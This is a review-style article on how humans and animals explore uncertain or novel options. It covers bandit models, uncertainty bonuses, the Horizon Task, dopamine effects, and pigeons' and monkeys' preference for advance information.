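# Directed exploration, neophobia and ambiguity aversion in human and animal decision-making

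## Exploration, uncertainty and irreversible loss: the basic ideas

Directed exploration, neophobia and ambiguity aversion are three ways in which people and other animals respond to options they know little about. Directed exploration is choosing an option because it is less well known and trying it would be informative. Neophobia is hesitating to approach something, or avoiding it, because it is new. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds when nothing favours the known ones. Both seeking and avoiding the unknown can be sensible, since an untried food may be better than everything in the current diet but may also be poisonous.

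### The bandit problem

Much of the theory starts from the bandit problem. In each round, a chooser picks one of several options, sees its reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible in total. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who worried about the cruelty of running a medical trial without shifting patients towards the drug that seemed to be working. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied mice in T-shaped mazes, where the mice did not know which end held food. For a similar experiment on people, they used a slot machine with two levers, called a "two-armed bandit".

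Suppose a player has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever paid $10 twice and nothing three times, an average of $4. The right lever paid $10 once, an average of $2. Ten pulls remain. The player can exploit, which means pulling the lever that looks better so far, or explore, which means using some pulls on the right lever in case its poor record was bad luck.

Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on the horizon, the number of choices that remain. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a diner choosing between a favourite sushi roll and a new one that could be delicious or disgusting. For tonight's dinner alone, the favourite is usually the better choice. But a diner who will come back for years can order a superb discovery again at every later visit. When only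 one choice remains, information can't improve a later one, and experimenters have used this fact to separate a preference for information from a preference for gambling.

The problem can be solved exactly in one special case, where the rounds never end and a reward's value falls by a fixed proportion with each round of delay. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, note that the best policy in this case is to choose the option with the highest Gittins index, a score calculated separately for each option. In general, the best policy requires planning through the possible sequences of outcomes, and researchers mostly use simpler rules.

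### Risk, ambiguity, novelty and hazard

Suppose a forager finds a kind of mushroom she has never seen. A mushroom is novel to her if she has rarely or never encountered its kind, whatever she believes about its taste. Risk is variation in outcomes whose probabilities she knows. She would face risk if she could identify the species and knew that one specimen in five tastes bitter. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. She faces ambiguity if she does not know what share of the mushrooms that look like this one are edible, much as bettors in Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment do not know the mix of balls in an urn. Hazard is the probability that eating the mushroom will seriously harm her.

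These properties often occur together, but they need not. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues) describes 39 suspected poisonings in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026. The patients had eaten wild mushrooms containing amatoxins, which destroy liver cells. Thirty-two recovered, three needed liver transplants and four died. The hazard was serious, but the mushrooms did not seem new to many of the patients, who had gathered similar-looking ones in other countries. One man died after eating mushrooms like those he had eaten in Mexico. By 22 May the California Department of Public Health (2026) had counted 50 mushroom poisonings since November, still with four deaths.

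About one patient in ten died, but the risk of dying from eating such a mushroom is probably lower. The investigators counted only people who went to hospital with liver injury, and they thought milder cases had gone unreported. The risk is lower still for a forager who cannot identify the mushroom, because it may be harmless. If one lookalike in ten were poisonous and a poisonous one killed one eater in ten, the forager's chance of dying from eating one would be 1%.

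Novelty also differs from uncertainty. Someone can be quite sure where an unfamiliar path leads and still want to take it because they have seldom been there. In *Novelty is not surprise*, people searched for a reward through a series of linked states, and a preference for rarely visited states explained their choices better than a preference for uncertain outcomes did. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found that people searching for money tended to move towards novel places even when exploring did not help them.

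### Uncertainty that learning can remove

Experience reduces some kinds of uncertainty but not others. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, illustrate this with a bakery. A pastry tastes slightly different each time, and this variation, which they call risk, persists however often a customer buys it. A customer who has tried the pastry only once is also unsure of its average quality. This estimation uncertainty fades with further tries. They add that lay people tend to use "risk" for the chance of a bad outcome, which is closer to hazard.

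Estimation uncertainty is closely related to ambiguity, since a person who does not know an option's probabilities usually does not know its average either. It can also return when an option changes. If the bakery hires a new pastry chef, for example, past experience becomes much less useful. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* calls the likelihood of such a sudden change "unexpected uncertainty", and defines risk as the uncertainty that would remain "even after the best of learning".

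Machine learning researchers usually call the removable part of uncertainty "epistemic" and the rest "aleatoric", but this division has recently been criticized. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) reviews the criticism, including an observation by Baan and colleagues that where an uncertainty comes from and whether it can be reduced are separate questions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the two categories with measures derived from a particular decision and the losses associated with it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps the terms but treats uncertainty as reducible only with respect to a stated resource.

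A forager who is unsure whether a type of mushroom is safe can reduce that uncertainty by eating more of them or by taking a spore print, the pattern that a fresh cap leaves on paper within a day. Eating more could poison the forager, while a spore print helps an expert to identify the species without putting anyone in danger. High variability alone is no reason to explore. The outcomes of a lottery with published odds vary widely, but buying a ticket teaches a player nothing useful about those odds.

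### The uncertainty bonus

A simple rule covers both attraction to the unknown and avoidance of it:

value = estimated mean + b × uncertainty

The chooser scores every option this way and takes the one with the highest score. The added amount is an uncertainty bonus when b is positive and a penalty when b is negative. *A New Knowledge Gradient-based Method for Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2021) gives the same expression under its usual name, upper confidence bound, with the standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty.

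Suppose option A gives a certain reward of 5. Option B has an estimated mean of 4, and the chooser's belief about its true mean has a standard deviation of 2. If b = 1, B scores 4 + 2 = 6 and the chooser takes it, but if b = −1, B scores 4 − 2 = 2 and the chooser takes A. The chooser switches at b = 0.5, where the two scores are equal.

A positive b is one way to implement optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating an unknown option as if it were as good as the evidence still allows. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the general method, which is to find the most favourable environment that remains plausible given the data and act as if it were the true one.

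The recipe works because its mistakes are temporary. If B is poor, the optimist tries it, lowers her estimate of its mean, becomes less uncertain about it, and goes back to A. A pessimist with b = −1 never tries B, so she never learns about it, even if its true mean is 9. If the beliefs in the example follow a normal distribution, there is a 31% chance that B is better than A, in which case she loses a little on every round for as long as she plays.

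A chooser without any bonus may still try B now and then through random exploration, in which choices vary without aiming at the less known option. One such method, Thompson sampling, draws a possible value for each option from the chooser's beliefs and picks the option with the higher draw. Here it selects B 31% of the time. Binz and Endres link directed exploration to the difference between the two options' uncertainties, and Thompson sampling to their combined uncertainty. Greater combined uncertainty makes choices more variable.

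The formula describes choices but not the process that produces them. An animal can behave as if b were positive without estimating a standard deviation. The extra value may also come from novelty rather than uncertainty. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* found that a model best fitted people's choices in a reward-learning task when it gave new stimuli a higher starting value than familiar ones.

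### A first try that may be fatal

As Lattimore and Szepesvári point out, the standard bandit problem assumes that today's decision never affects the choices and rewards available tomorrow. Someone who chooses a bad meal, for example, loses only that meal. This assumption fails when a loss is terminal, meaning that no further reward or learning is possible after it.

Suppose that, in the choice between options A and B, the first try of B yields 4 on average and reveals B's true mean, but also ends the game with probability p. If the game continues, T choices remain, and B is safe for all of them.

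A survivor knows what B is worth and can take the better option every time: B if its true mean is above 5, A otherwise. The average value of that better option is 5 plus the average amount by which B exceeds 5, counting zero whenever B falls short. For a normal distribution this amount has a closed form, which *Regret Bounds for Expected Improvement Algorithms in Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2022) derives as

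uΦ(u/v) + vφ(u/v)

Here u is the estimated mean of B minus the value of A, v is the standard deviation, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the normal density. With u = 4 − 5 = −1 and v = 2, the two terms are −0.309 and 0.704, which sum to 0.396 after rounding. Each later choice is therefore worth 5.396 on average to a survivor, compared with 5 to someone who stays with A.

Trying B yields 4 + (1 − p) × T × 5.396 in total. Staying with A yields 5 + 5T. Trying B is better only if

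p < (0.396T − 1) / (5.396T)

The numerator is the net gain from exploring when there is no danger, which is 0.396 for every later choice, minus the average loss of 1 point on the first try. The denominator is the total a survivor can expect to collect afterwards, which is what the explorer would lose by dying.

| Later choices (T) | Net gain from trying B if it is safe | Future reward at stake | Highest acceptable p |
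|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 10.8 | none |
| 3 | 0.2 | 16.2 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 38.6 | 539.6 | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 394.6 | 5,395.6 | 7.3% |

A longer horizon raises both the value of information and the value of what can be lost, so the acceptable hazard levels off just above 7.3% as the game gets longer. Above that level, a longer horizon makes trying B worse. At p = 8%, trying B lowers the score by an average of 1.4 points when T is 10 and 4.6 points when T is 100.

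Uncertainty about B's reward still favours the attempt. If the standard deviation were 4 instead of 2, the ceiling on p would rise from 7.3% to 18.6%, because a survivor can abandon a bad B and keep a very good one. Uncertainty about p itself does not affect this single decision. A chooser who thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 10% should act as if it were 5%. Penalising uncertainty makes sense here only as a proxy for hazard, when less familiar options also tend to be more dangerous.

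The calculation makes two questionable assumptions, that death is no worse than the loss of future reward and that B is safe after one success. If every later choice of B carried the same hazard, the acceptable p would fall towards zero as the horizon grew. A chooser with a long future would then have little reason to choose B until the last few rounds, whatever the first try revealed.

Ruin can also come gradually. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study a chooser who starts with a budget, adds every gain or loss to it, and must stop when nothing is left. Their examples are an investor who can go broke and a drug trial that stops if patients do too badly. Even a chooser who knows the best option can be ruined. If each round pays +1 or −1 and the best option wins 60% of the time, a chooser who starts with a budget of 3 and always picks that option has a 6.4%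 chance of losing it all in the first three rounds.

In the ordinary bandit problem, a good rule's average shortfall per round, compared with always choosing the best option, approaches zero as the game gets longer. Riou and colleagues prove that no rule can achieve the equivalent in every survival problem. A standard algorithm does most of its exploring in the early rounds, when a bad choice in a survival problem can end the game. A successful policy has to start by exploiting options that look good, before it can risk exploring.

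### Bonus or penalty

People's choices do not show a consistent sign for b. In *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012) propose that the motive to learn about the unknown, which may hold new rewards, competes with the motive to avoid it because it may be dangerous. They examined the choices of 62 people in a game with six options, each of which could win or lose one or two Swiss francs or pay nothing. An option's average payoff could switch from positive to negative, or from negative to positive, without warning.

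A model that subtracted estimation uncertainty from an option's value had already fitted these choices better than one that added it. The fit improved when the model also included a bonus for unchosen options that had probably just changed. This combined model fitted 82% of the participants better than a model with the change bonus alone. So the same people avoided options they knew poorly but explored unchosen options that seemed to have changed.

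In simulations of the game, subtracting uncertainty earned more money than adding it, and the combined rule earned the most. One likely reason is that the game changed frequently, which made knowledge outdated and reduced what exploring could earn. Terminal loss cannot be the reason, because players could not lose the chance to keep playing. Other experiments had found that people were drawn to uncertain options. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts conjecture that caution was weaker in those experiments because little money was at stake, but they did not test this by varying the size of the losses in their own experiment.

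It remains unclear when people and animals act as if b were positive, when they act as if it were negative, and what the pattern shows about safety. Avoiding unfamiliar options protects them only to the extent that the dangerous options are also unfamiliar, which was not the case for many of the poisoned foragers in California.

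## Evidence that people and animals seek out uncertain options

In an ordinary bandit game, it is hard to tell whether people are responding to an option's value or to their uncertainty about it. When people choose freely, they play the option that looks better more often and so learn more about it. The option they know less about therefore usually looks worse too. If they avoid it, the reason could be its lower apparent value or their uncertainty about it.

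### The Horizon Task

Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced a way around this problem in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). In their Horizon Task, a player faces two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. One machine pays more on average, but the payouts of both vary with a standard deviation of 8 points.

Each game starts with four forced choices, in which the experimenter decides which machine the player uses. In some games she sees one payout from one machine and three from the other (a 1-3 game). In the rest she sees two from each (a 2-2 game). She then makes either one or six free choices, and she knows in advance how many she will get. The analysis focuses on her first free choice.

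The forced choices break the link between value and uncertainty, because the number of payouts a player sees from a machine no longer depends on how good those payouts are. In a 1-3 game, the machine played once should look better than the other about as often as it looks worse, but the player knows less about it. Its average payout has a standard error of 8 points, compared with 4.6 for the machine played three times. In a 2-2 game, the standard error is 5.7 for both machines, so neither offers more information than the other.

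Comparing the two horizons isolates exploration. With one free choice left, a player can't use anything she learns, but she may still pick the less known machine because she likes a gamble, or avoid it because she dislikes ambiguity. The same taste should affect the first of six free choices, when she also has five later choices in which to use what she learns. Subtracting her preference for the less known machine in short games from her preference in long games leaves the part that depends on future use. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* makes this point about individual differences in attitudes to ambiguity. The preference in short games may also depend on whether outcomes are gains or losses, since people in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* had an overall bias towards the uncertain option.

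Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, give the probability of choosing the left machine as

1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A·ΔI + B) / (√2·σ)))

ΔR is the left machine's average payout so far minus the right machine's, and B is any general preference for the left side. ΔI is 1 if the left machine is the less known one, −1 if the right machine is, and 0 in a 2-2 game. A is the information bonus, measured in points, and σ is the noise in the decision.

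If A = 6, B = 0 and the less known machine trails by 10 points, the bonus cuts the deficit to 4 points. The player then chooses the less known machine 36% of the time with σ = 5 and 43% of the time with σ = 10. Directed exploration appears as a larger A in long games than in short ones, and random exploration appears as a larger σ, also in long games.

Both increased with the horizon in the 2014 experiment. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found both increases again in data pooled from several studies, covering 1,392 people aged 10 to 74 and 169,376 games.

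Choices that look like noise under the formula may follow patterns that it doesn't capture, so Luo and colleagues trained neural networks, which are more flexible, on the same choices. The networks fit the data better. But even with each player's identity as an input, they predicted 81.9% of first free choices in short games and only 75.9% in long ones. The gap was already present in each person's first game, and choices within long games became more predictable as the end approached.

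So the extra variability depends on how many choices remain, which suggests that people regulate it. It may not be truly random. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the networks had no information about where players were looking or whether they were bored, and either could affect a choice. Feng and colleagues used response times to study the mechanism and found that the difference in payouts influenced decisions less in long games. This mattered much more than any change in how much evidence players required before choosing.

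### Relative and total uncertainty

Samuel Gershman developed another method, which estimates both kinds of exploration from every choice in a game. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, applied it to 31 people who played a two-machine game in a brain scanner. The probability of choosing machine 1 is

Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

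V is the difference between the two estimated means. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the player's beliefs about those means, relative uncertainty (RU) is σ₁ − σ₂ and total uncertainty (TU) is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly each term affects choices.

The second term represents directed exploration. Adding b × uncertainty to each machine's value changes the difference between the machines' scores by b × RU, so a positive w₂ means that the player favours the machine they know less about.

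The third term represents random exploration by Thompson sampling. The difference between the values drawn for the two machines has a mean of V and a standard deviation of TU, so machine 1 is chosen with probability Φ(V/TU). If σ₁ = 4 and σ₂ = 3, then TU = 5, and a machine with a 2-point lead is chosen 66% of the time. Doubling both uncertainties reduces this to 58%.

Tomov and colleagues varied relative and total uncertainty separately. "Safe" machines paid the same amount throughout a block of trials, while "risky" machines paid amounts that varied around a fixed average. Pairing a risky machine with a safe one creates relative uncertainty, and replacing two safe machines with two risky ones raises total uncertainty.

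Players favoured the risky machine when both machines had the same expected reward. The fitted weights were 0.166 for value and 0.175 for relative uncertainty. Ignoring the third term, which had a small weight, this gives a b of about 1.05, so players would give up roughly one point of expected reward for each extra point of standard deviation. Choices also seemed less sensitive to value when both machines were risky, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The trial-by-trial estimate of w₃ was more clearly above zero.

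This design has no short games as a baseline, so players could also be choosing the risky machine because they like variable payouts. The trial-by-trial analysis partly separates the two explanations, because uncertainty about a machine's average payout shrinks with play but the variability of its payouts does not.

Directed and random exploration also seem to rely on partly different brain regions. Tomov and colleagues found that activity near the front of the right prefrontal cortex varied with relative uncertainty, while activity in a region further back varied with total uncertainty. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, magnetic stimulation of the frontmost region affected only directed exploration.

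### Searching among related options

The slot machines in these games are unrelated, but most real options resemble others, so a forager who finds berries on one bush has reason to try the next. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* (Meder, Sterf and colleagues, 2026) used a game with a grid of 64 tiles, in which neighbouring tiles gave similar numbers of points. Players had 25 clicks to collect points, and could use each one to reveal a new tile or click a known one again.

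Their model first estimates each tile's reward by generalising from the tiles already seen. It assumes that the correlation between the rewards of two tiles a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2λ²), where a larger λ means broader generalisation. When λ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 for adjacent tiles and 0.01 for tiles three steps apart. The model then adds an uncertainty bonus to each tile's expected reward and converts these scores into choice probabilities, so choices are partly random.

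To see how this directs search, suppose a player has revealed one tile, the average reward is 0, and the variance of an unknown, distant tile is 1. If the bonus equals the variance of the player's belief, the scores are as follows.

| First tile's reward | Click it again | Try an adjacent tile | Try a tile three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above average | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| 1 below average | −1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

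After a good result, an adjacent tile scores highest because it probably also gives a high reward and is still fairly uncertain. Moving further away is better after a bad result. Without generalisation, every unseen tile would have the same score, so the bonus would not help in choosing between them. Earlier experiments with healthy people, in games with up to 121 options, supported this combination of generalisation and optimism. In Meder and colleagues' experiment, removing either part made the model's predictions worse.

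### Dopamine and directed exploration

Meder and colleagues used the grid game to study Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's dopamine system. They randomly assigned 68 patients to play either after a dose of levodopa, which the body converts to dopamine, or shortly before their next dose. The comparison group was 35 people with nerve damage outside the brain.

The patients waiting for their next dose returned to known tiles in 3% of their choices, compared with 16% for medicated patients and 26% for the comparison group. They also earned much less. According to the model, they had a larger uncertainty bonus than the other groups but a similar average level of random exploration.

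This may partly reflect difficulty in using what they had learned. In the grid game, new tiles are always more uncertain than those already seen, so a player who fails to return to good tiles can seem attracted to uncertainty. The unmedicated patients searched in much the same way after high and low rewards, and they usually clicked next to their previous tile. According to the model's estimates, they also generalised less than the comparison group.

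In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020) tested 31 healthy men on a restless bandit, a game in which each machine's average payout drifts over time. Each man played once on levodopa, once on haloperidol, which blocks some dopamine receptors, and once on a placebo. Levodopa reduced the share of directed exploratory choices by 2.8 percentage points compared with the placebo and had no clear effect on random exploration. The researchers had predicted that it would increase both. Haloperidol had no clear effect on either.

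### Uncertainty and novelty in other animals

The evidence for an uncertainty bonus is less direct in other animals. In their review *Balancing exploration and exploitation with information and randomization*, Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that many organisms combine a bias for information with random choice. But the monkey and rodent findings cited in the human studies above mainly concern randomness or novelty.

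Luo and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which choice-related signals in the prefrontal cortex were weaker during random exploration. Chakroun and colleagues cite research on mice with fewer dopamine transporters, the proteins that clear dopamine from the space between cells. These mice had higher dopamine levels and explored more at random. Meder and colleagues cite research in which monkeys preferred novel options more strongly when a drug blocked the same transporter.

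That last result is the closest to directed exploration, but a monkey has rarely seen a new option and doesn't know its value, and it could be responding to either fact. A clearer test would offer two pictures that the animal has seen equally often, but where it knows more about the rewards from one than from the other. If the animal preferred the picture it knew less about, and more strongly when it had many choices left, an uncertainty bonus would be the natural explanation.

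Meder and colleagues consider the monkey result consistent with their own. But blocking the transporter leaves more dopamine between cells, whereas their unmedicated patients had too little. The two results seem to conflict unless dopamine affects attraction to novelty and to uncertainty differently.

### When novelty and uncertainty come apart

Experiments with people can separate the two more cleanly. Modirshanechi and colleagues analysed the choices of 57 people who clicked through 61 linked images. A chain of six images led to a reward. Wrong turns led to two trap images, where one of the three possible clicks led back to the start. A side exit from the chain led to 50 images that followed one another at random. One click always led out of this region, and nothing in it brought people closer to a reward.

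Participants had to find a reward five times. They knew there were three rewards, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters had made two practically impossible to reach. Those who found the 2-franc reward had good reason to keep searching, and they continued to visit the random region. Their searches were no shorter in the fifth round than in the second. Those who found the 4-franc reward explored less, but some still visited the region even though they had nothing left to gain. Most participants did not seem lost, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the whole route from the traps to the last image before the reward.

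Someone seeking information would eventually lose interest in the random region, because further visits teach her little once she knows it is random. Someone seeking novelty could stay interested for much longer, since each of the 50 images remains fairly unfamiliar. A model that rewarded novelty predicted people's choices better than models that rewarded information or surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that the model, which has about 30 parameters, is better understood as a summary of the choices than as a theory of how people made them.

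Participants also learned to avoid the traps during their first search, before they had received any reward. Novelty seeking can explain this without any fear of harm. There were only two trap images, so the images quickly became familiar, and a novelty seeker would soon prefer to be elsewhere. Participants could learn this way only because they could leave the traps.

Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, separated novelty from uncertainty in a simpler game. They asked 122 people aged 8 to 27 to look for coins in three hiding places. Each round after the first included two hiding places from earlier rounds and one new one. A new creature with its own favourite places hid the coins each time, so a familiar place could be as uncertain as a new one.

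When two places had nearly equal expected value, adults chose the more novel one 58.3% of the time but the more uncertain one only 41.9% of the time. Children were just as attracted to novelty, choosing the more novel place 59.1% of the time. They chose the more uncertain place 52.7% of the time, which was not clear evidence of a preference, but they took longer to choose uncertain places, so they did notice uncertainty. This suggests that children explore more than adults partly because they do not share adults' aversion to uncertainty, rather than because novelty attracts them more.

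People may be more willing to approach uncertainty when they don't have to give up rewards to do so. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants sampled cards from pairs of decks on four tables, then took a test in which they could use what they had learned to win rewards. Uncertainty about a table predicted their choices better than the information they could expect to gain from it. They also tended to return to tables they had already seen more often, because those tables were harder to learn. Attraction to novelty would have led them to choose the tables they had seen less often.

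### Why estimates of the bonus disagree

If an uncertainty bonus were a stable trait, a person who had a large bonus in one game should also have a large one in another. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) tested this with three games that people played in two sessions six weeks apart. The final sample included 175 people who completed both sessions.

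| Game | Bonus in session 1 | Bonus in session 2 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Task (long games minus short games) | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.30 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Restless bandit | −0.41 | −0.47 | 0.51 |

The models use different scales, so the signs of the bonuses can be compared across games but their sizes can't. The average participant had a positive bonus in two games and a negative one in the third. Reliability, which would be 1 if people kept their relative positions perfectly between sessions, was poor in the Horizon Task and moderate in the other two games. People's bonuses in the Horizon Task were also only weakly correlated with their bonuses in the other two (0.12 and 0.17).

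The positive result in the Horizon Task also needs careful interpretation, because it is the bonus in long games minus the bonus in short ones. If b is −1 in short games and 0 in long ones, the difference is +1, even though the player never seeks uncertainty. Witte and colleagues found a similar pattern. In long games alone, the bonus was slightly positive in the first session and indistinguishable from zero in the second. They concluded that participants mostly avoided uncertainty in short games and stopped avoiding it in long ones.

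But their version of the task gave people little reason to explore, because with the payouts they used, trying the less known machine first in a long game never changed which machine looked better. They also did not display earlier payouts, so players had to remember them. A weak bonus under these conditions does not show that people ignore useful information.

The negative result in the restless bandit is more puzzling, because simulations showed that players would have earned more by seeking out uncertain machines. One possible explanation is perseveration, the tendency to repeat the previous choice regardless of value or uncertainty, which Chakroun and colleagues warn can distort estimates of exploration. The machine a player has just used is usually the least uncertain one, because playing it gives information about its current average while the averages of the others drift unseen. A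 player who sticks with it out of habit therefore appears to be avoiding uncertainty.

The distortion can be large even in a simple case. Suppose two machines have equal expected payouts, and the player's uncertainty is 4 points for the one she has just used and 6 points for the other. She ignores uncertainty but repeats her last choice 70% of the time. In a model with no term for repetition, the 2-point difference in uncertainty has to account for the odds of 70 to 30. In the kind of model that Witte and colleagues used for the restless bandit, b would be −ln(70/30)/2, or about −0.42, instead of 0.

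That is close to their actual estimates of −0.41 and −0.47, and their model of this game had no term for repetition. The match shows that a fairly modest habit would be enough to produce the result, though it does not prove that habit caused it. The main analysis by Nussenbaum and colleagues also left out repetition, so habit might explain part of the adults' apparent aversion to uncertainty. Chakroun and colleagues found evidence of both repetition and an uncertainty bonus in their version of the restless bandit, where the model that best predicted choices had a separate term for each.

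## Paying for information that cannot be used

In the short games of the Horizon Task, players have no later choice in which to use what they learn. Other experiments charge for non-instrumental information, which cannot change any later choice or outcome. Someone who cares only about reward should pay nothing for it.

Suppose a lottery ticket pays 20 cents half the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 10 cents on average. Its owner can sell it before the draw for 8 cents to someone who doesn't know the result. If she learns the result early, she can keep a winning ticket and sell a losing one, which earns her 14 cents on average. The news is therefore worth 4 cents to her. If she can't sell the ticket, she gets 10 cents on average whether she knows or not, and the news is worth nothing. In general, the value of information to a reward maximizer is

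(average reward from choosing after the news) − (average reward from choosing without it)

This is zero whenever the news could not change the choice.

### What monkeys give up to know early

*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual test to experiments almost 75 years earlier, in which pigeons and rats worked to produce signals that predicted food but did not affect how much they got. In the modern version, an animal chooses between two options and then waits a few seconds for a possible reward. One option shows a cue that reveals whether the reward is coming, while the other shows an uninformative cue.

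In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), two macaques chose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later they received a big or a small amount of water, with equal probability. Before the water came, they saw a cue whose shape showed the amount if they had chosen one target but was random if they had chosen the other. Within days, one monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time and the other did so almost always.

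The monkeys may have used the warning to prepare their mouths for the water. To test this, the researchers added a second cue that always revealed the amount before the water arrived, so the monkeys had time to prepare whichever target they chose. They still preferred to find out immediately. When the two colours swapped meanings, the monkeys switched to the one that was now informative.

The researchers also recorded from 47 probable dopamine neurons. Such cells typically fire more when an animal's prospects improve and less when they worsen. Many of the recorded neurons likewise fired more when a target signaled that information was coming than when it signaled a random cue. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information.

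Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin then measured how much water monkeys would give up to learn the result of a gamble early. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys chose to learn the result immediately even when the winnings were up to 25% smaller. They were also more eager to know when more water was at stake.

### The pigeons' bad bargain

Pigeons give up much more. In a 2010 experiment at the University of Kentucky, eight pigeons chose between two options. Each option led to one of two coloured lights and a 10-second wait.

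| | Signalled option | Unsignalled option |
|---|---|---|
| First colour (20% of trials) | Food every time | Food half the time |
| Second colour (80% of trials) | No food | Food half the time |
| Portions of food in 100 trials | 20 | 50 |

A pigeon that always takes the signalled option gets 20 portions of food in every 100 trials, 60% less than the 50 it could have had. By the twelfth session, the birds chose that option 97% of the time, which would give them about 21 portions from 100 free choices.

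The birds could tell which option gave more food. In the last phase, the experimenters made both colours of the signalled option uninformative, so that food followed each one 20% of the time. The birds then chose this option only 12% of the time, which would give them about 46 portions per 100 choices.

The preference also persists when good news becomes rarer. Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, started with a 50% chance of food from both options, then cut the chance from the signalled one to 25% and finally to 12.5%. The pigeons continued to prefer it, even when it gave them only a quarter as much food as the other option. Starlings may give up even more food. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, cite an experiment in which starlings preferred a signalled 5% chance of food to an unsignalled 50% chance.

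### What people pay, and when they prefer not to know

People also pay for information they cannot use, though usually less. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Bennett, Bode and colleagues ran two experiments with 40 people each. In every round, a lottery paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. While waiting for the result, players watched five cards turn over one by one. They could choose a set whose colours revealed the result or one whose colours were unrelated to it.

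The informative set of cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, and players paid only if they won. At the highest price, a player who always bought the information would lose an average of 2.5 cents per round from an average prize of 10 cents. Players bought less often as the price rose and when the cards turned over more slowly, but some continued to buy at 5 cents. Overall, they chose the informative cards on 44% of trials in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and gave up just under 3% of their available winnings.

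Participants in *When knowledge hurts* also accepted pain in exchange for information they could not use, and earlier experiments found that people would make a physical effort for it.

But some people prefer not to know. In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2018, participants chose to learn about good prospects more often than bad ones, and they were willing to pay both to find out and to avoid finding out. A reward maximizer would not pay to avoid information either, since she could disregard it.

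Bari and Gershman (2025), in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, found a similar bias in 227 people. Participants imagined waiting an hour to find out whether they would win or lose $1,000, and said whether they would pay $0, $5 or $100 to know immediately. They were more eager to know when the event was a win. These choices were hypothetical, so they may not show what people would pay with real money.

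### Why useless news might be attractive

Several explanations fit a general preference for information, but they differ in what they predict about bad news.

| Explanation | Why the informative option appeals | Expected response to a bad-news cue |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing uncertainty | Not knowing is unpleasant, or finding out is pleasant | Seek it as eagerly as good news |
| Pleasure of anticipation | Waiting for a reward is more enjoyable when it is certain | Avoid it, because it brings dread or disappointment |
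| Conditioned reinforcement | The good signal becomes attractive because food follows it | Ignore it or mildly avoid it |
| Foraging rule | In nature, an animal could act on the news | Use it to stop waiting and look elsewhere |

The evidence that animals seek information to reduce uncertainty is strongest in primates. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* that people and monkeys combine the value of information with the value of rewards in very similar ways, and that both want information more when they are more uncertain. Rats also chose the informative option in an experiment where no conspicuous cue announced food.

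Pigeons' choices are harder to explain this way. When Roper and Zentall gave both options the same chance of food, pigeons chose the signalled one 98% of the time if that chance was 12.5%, but only 68% of the time if it was 87.5%. Food is equally hard to predict in both cases, because a 12.5% chance of getting it is as uncertain as a 12.5% chance of not getting it. Another pigeon experiment found that the preference grew with uncertainty. But if pigeons simply wanted to know the outcome, they should also seek a signal that clearly announces only bad news, and they do not seem to.

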